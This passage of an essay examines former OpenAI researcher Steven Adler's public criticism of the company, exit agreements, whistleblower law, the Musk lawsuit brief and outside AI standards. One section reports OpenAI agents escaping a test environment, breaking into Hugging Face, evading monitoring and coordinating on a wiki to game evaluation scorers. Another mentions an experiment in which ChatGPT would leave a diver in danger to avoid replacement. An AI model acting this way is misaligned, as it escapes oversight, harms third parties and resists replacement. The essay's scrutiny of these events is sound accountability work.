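This request is modest and fair. The 65% to 80% figure describes a change in how the model replies, as graded under OpenAI's own standards, not in how users are faring. Earlier figures would not settle everything, because some people would have had a mental health crisis without ever using a chatbot. A steady rate of 0.07% might therefore mean that ChatGPT causes no psychosis or that it causes a good deal. Finding out which is true would require following the same users over time, which only OpenAI or researchers with its data could do. OpenAI also cautioned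 that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably.

Altman had already defended the plan against critics by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to treat adults like adults. That responds to moral objections to erotica but not to a request for data.

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to early 2026. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. By then, staff, advisers and investors had raised concerns. There is no sign that Adler's essay was the deciding factor.

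### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. OpenAI learned of it only about a week later. The company asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, and on 26 August it published its own 37-page report alongside their 91-page one. Adler responded with a post titled *OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered*.

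According to Fortune (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor conducted the outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and had six days at OpenAI's offices. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research (2026) noted that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both fell outside the agreement with OpenAI, which covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack on Hugging Face.

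The reviewers disclosed that OpenAI redacted parts of their report and suggested other changes, and that they edited its emphasis and tone, among other things, in response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and Redwood Research said that confirming the company's claims was outside the review's scope. The review therefore does not confirm OpenAI's account of why its monitoring failed and what it has since repaired, although a casual reader who sees the two reports together might assume it does.

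The reviewers also depended on OpenAI's technology. To analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts, they used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). They warned that this could weaken their findings. If a company's models share a blind spot, an investigator using one of them may miss what another model did.

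The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought a more lasting problem was that groups like METR need the goodwill of the companies they examine to keep their access. Both comments appear in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

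Despite these serious limits, the review was not a whitewash, since a company that wanted to hide everything would not have invited reviewers. They read the agents' raw reasoning, which companies rarely show to anyone, and METR called its access "an excellent precedent". The reviewers used this reasoning to correct the popular account that the agents were stealing test answers. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer.

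Most of what the reviewers could not examine was OpenAI's own conduct. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to early signals. Fortune reported that critics were still asking why OpenAI hadn't stopped the evaluation and paused training at that point, and why its security had been so weak. Forlini added that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't judge how much the wording contributed to what happened.

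OpenAI responded mainly with a list of fixes, including closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions and stricter isolation of models during tests. Representative Greg Casar of Texas had asked the company for the logs. Casar (2026) called its 31 August reply insufficient because it did not include them. The reply referred him to the METR and Redwood assessments, among other documents, but those assessments examined only one of the several incidents he had asked about.

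A week later, Reuters revealed that another group of OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German wiki to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company described the episode as similar to cases it had already disclosed and said the industry had no standard for reporting them, as Nolan reported.

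That last point is true, and it also supports Adler's position. The reviewers, confined to one week in July, could not have found the wiki, and a public that relied on OpenAI's own reports would not have known to ask about it. OpenAI said in September that it would publish a voluntary framework for reporting incidents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not have covered these events.

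## What leaving allowed him to say and do

The OpenAI employees who knew about the German wiki spoke anonymously. Adler had left almost two years earlier and could not have had their information, but he could criticise the company under his own name in the *New York Times*.

An employee can directly change what a company does. Adler improved OpenAI's content filter by adjusting its thresholds. He didn't need a law or a public campaign to do this, and nobody outside the company could have done it.

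Adler found on the AGI Readiness team that employees see less than outsiders tend to assume. He told The Cognitive Revolution that silence inside a lab usually means that few people know about a decision. If so, employees who stay would do better to ask their colleagues whether they agree than to assume they do because nobody has objected.

After leaving, Adler could choose his own subjects. Between early April and mid-August 2025, he published a dozen newsletter posts. In one he described an afternoon playing a rogue AI in a crisis simulation. In another he disputed the claim that more than 1,000 state AI bills threatened innovation, pointing out that 40% of them barely mention AI. OpenAI was arguing against a patchwork of state rules at the time, so that post would have been awkward for an employee to publish.

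None of this required secret information. The main advantage Adler kept after leaving OpenAI was a good sense of which questions to ask. When he did draw on his time there, his knowledge was getting old. His essay on erotica, for example, relied on events from more than four years earlier. Former employees also generally still owe the company confidentiality about things like unreleased models and training methods, which limits how much they can fill gaps in the public record from memory.

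Some current staff now speak publicly too. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment agreed with a departing colleague that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's head of research published his own concerns the same week. Evidently a lab will tolerate staff talking about the dangers of AI in general, but it may be less tolerant of an employee who says the company broke a specific promise, which is the kind of criticism Adler often makes.

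Outside assessors may come to have some of the advantages of both employees and outside critics. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. These assessors should have more current information than a former employee, but they still need OpenAI's permission to work there.

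### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Before the report, the public had no way to tell whether a former employee was silent because of a contract or because they had nothing to complain about.

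Sam Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the clause was mutual.

Adler left six months later. There is no public evidence that he ever agreed to such a clause, and his ten weeks of silence after leaving are not evidence that he did, since people have many reasons to wait.

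That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which *TIME* covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). The employees asked companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for staff who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

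OpenAI has since published its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Anthropic to publish a full policy too. Publishing a policy is progress, but the company can still rewrite it.

California's SB 53 goes further by barring frontier developers, since January 2026, from punishing or contractually silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects those employees if they report a breach of the law, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

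SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. An engineer on another team who learned about something like the wiki might not qualify, and a safety researcher who took the story to a newspaper would not.

EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect former employees. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect Americans who report serious dangers from AI, even if the company has broken no law. For now, someone in California who wants to argue in public, as Adler does, mostly has to leave first or rely on their employer to tolerate it.

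### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025 Adler and 11 other former employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief, which is advice from someone who is not a party to the case. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

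At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and OpenAI planned to end that control. The former employees argued that ending it "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). The reasoning is that a business with investors is under pressure to make money, so someone with a duty to the mission must be able to overrule the business if profit and safety conflict. The group also said the structure had attracted people who cared about safety, according to the technology site The Decoder.

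One of the 12, Todor Markov, alleged that Altman had misled employees about the exit agreements and called him "a person of low integrity". Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his view of Altman's character with some care.

The brief is useful evidence of what OpenAI told the people it was recruiting, because the authors had been there, but weaker evidence of what would happen if the nonprofit lost control, which was a prediction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief. She said that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage, but she did not find the assertions wrong.

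On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had real power over the restructuring. In a second campaign, less than two weeks after the brief, a group including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published an open letter against the plan and sent it to the nonprofit's board, as Fortune reported. Lessig signed the letter too. The brief probably helped by bringing publicity to the campaign against the plan, but the court had refused to accept it, and its share of the credit is probably small.

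In August 2025 more than 100 experts, former staff, public figures and organisations signed another letter demanding transparency about the new plan, according to the advocacy group Encode (2025). OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control under an agreement with California's attorney general.

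The Foundation's formal control of the company may not mean much if the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. One of the other two, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the April 2025 letter, saw early signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as the agreements intended and might lack the staff and access to do so. The group acknowledged that much of the relevant information isn't public.

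Both reviews come from opponents of the restructuring, so they are not independent confirmation that the brief was right. But the boards do overlap, and this is a problem for the brief's theory because a director who also has to think about the company's investors is poorly placed to overrule the company on anyone's behalf.

The lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW.

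### Guidelight AI Standards

In the same month, Adler founded Guidelight AI Standards with Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who had helped organise the April 2025 letter. Guidelight sets standards for how frontier AI companies should behave, including one on transparency. In August 2026 it graded five companies on how well they oversee their internal use of AI.

Guidelight's written standard is a natural next step from Adler's newsletter. Much of his criticism of OpenAI concerned results it had not published, and a company can reply that nobody had asked for them or that there was no agreed way to report them. A written standard weakens that reply because it sets out in advance what a company should disclose. But Guidelight has no legal power to make a company comply.

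Investors may have more influence. Guidelight produced a report on Musk's AI company, xAI, for potential investors in SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. Before the share sale, former OpenAI staff and several AI safety nonprofits also wrote to potential investors. They asked whether SpaceX would keep competing at the frontier and, if so, whether it would adopt the safety practices "upon which its peers are converging", as quoted in JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*.

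This approach might reach investors who would never read a safety report for its own sake but would read one about a risk to the share price. Companies selling shares to the public also have legal duties to disclose such risks. The immediate effect seems to have been small. SpaceX went public on 12 June and raised $75 billion, the full amount it had reportedly hoped for. Four days later another group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the filing had left out important details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

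Guidelight may soon have a much larger counterpart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies know far more about their own systems than Guidelight does and could agree to be bound by the rules, but they would be writing those rules for themselves. An outside organisation's standards could be useful even if no company adopts them, because people could compare the industry's standards with them.

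### Other departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although by his account this put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal helped to expose the agreements, and OpenAI then changed them and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. No one can show as clear an effect from Adler's departure. Kokotajlo also signed the amicus brief and now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development.

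Miles Brundage, who had led Adler's last team, left on better terms. He wanted more freedom to publish and thought some of his research would have more impact from outside the industry. He thinks AI companies shouldn't be allowed to "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier AI companies and works on standards for them.

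Brundage and more than 30 co-authors have proposed four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if a company is trying to deceive the auditor. Auditors would need secure access to companies' confidential information. This addresses a weakness in Adler's position, since an outsider with a good standard can point out that a result is missing but can't find out why without access. It is difficult to get companies to grant such access on terms they don't control.

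David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

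That goes well beyond Adler's minimum testing period. The comparison with nuclear power is helpful on redundancy, because a single failed safeguard should not be enough to cause a disaster. It is less helpful on testing, because engineers know fairly well how a reactor can fail, while AI developers are still discovering what their models do. Robinson had more recent knowledge than Adler, and he spoke after the Hugging Face break-in, when people were more inclined to listen.

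The attention a warning gets seems to depend a lot on timing. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". His warning spread far beyond the technology press, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Adler had said similar things about racing 20 months earlier and got a few days of headlines.

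### Should he have stayed?

If the people most worried about AI leave a company, those who remain will be less worried on average. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, makes this argument half in jest, saying that once everyone who slows a company down has gone, the rest are free to rush. OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. The colleagues who left to found Anthropic had been more cautious about selling AI than those who stayed, and their departure also gave OpenAI a new competitor.

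How much this counts against Adler depends on what he could still have done at OpenAI. It would have been a real loss if he had left while leading the early deployment of GPT-4, but by November 2024 the company had disbanded his team. He could presumably have taken another safety job there and might have done useful work, since better tests and filters help even when a company is moving too fast. Speaking publicly is a small part of most safety researchers' work, so it may be reasonable to give it up for influence over a model before release.

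OpenAI could hire someone else to build tests, but far fewer people could explain to the public, from experience, how those tests worked and where they fell short. Leaving was probably reasonable for Adler, though it would be a bad rule for every worried employee to follow.

### Hype and bias

A common objection to warnings about AI is that they advertise the product. A company that says its technology might end the world is also saying the technology is extremely powerful. In 2023 the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared AI leaders to people shouting "hold me back!", as quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. In a newer version of the objection, critics told Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, that the industry's safety push is meant to sideline American companies that favour open-source models.

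Adler rejected the marketing charge in a post called "AI safety warnings are not marketing hype". The fear of extinction from AI is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, as David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, so the companies did not invent it to sell chatbots. They might still use it that way, and Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

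Some leaders make the suspicion worse. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Anthropic's chief executive makes it easy to dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf" when he describes extreme danger but proposes only timid policies. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) called the labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thought it would be foolish to ignore them.

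The objection has less force against Adler. He no longer works for an AI company, and the rules he wants would slow the companies down and cost them money. His experiments also made ChatGPT look unreliable, and a company would not want to advertise that its chatbot might leave a diver in danger to avoid being replaced. The objection applies better to his remark about being terrified by the pace of AI, because that makes the labs' technology sound formidable.

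Adler has interests of his own, however. His newsletter needs readers, and his standards organisation needs people to believe that the existing standards are poor. Former employees who speak out are also unusual, since those who left satisfied have little reason to write about it. The 12 people who signed the amicus brief were a tiny fraction of those who had worked at OpenAI.

People who stay at a company aren't neutral either. Brundage said he left partly to be less biased, and employees with equity stand to gain if the public trusts their company. A sensible reader would ask how much of a criticism depends on the critic's word. Anyone can compare the two versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and see that the requirement to test fine-tuned models narrowed. Adler's account of how little his team knew about upcoming models is harder to check, and it would be much more credible if colleagues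 who had no quarrel with OpenAI remembered the same thing.
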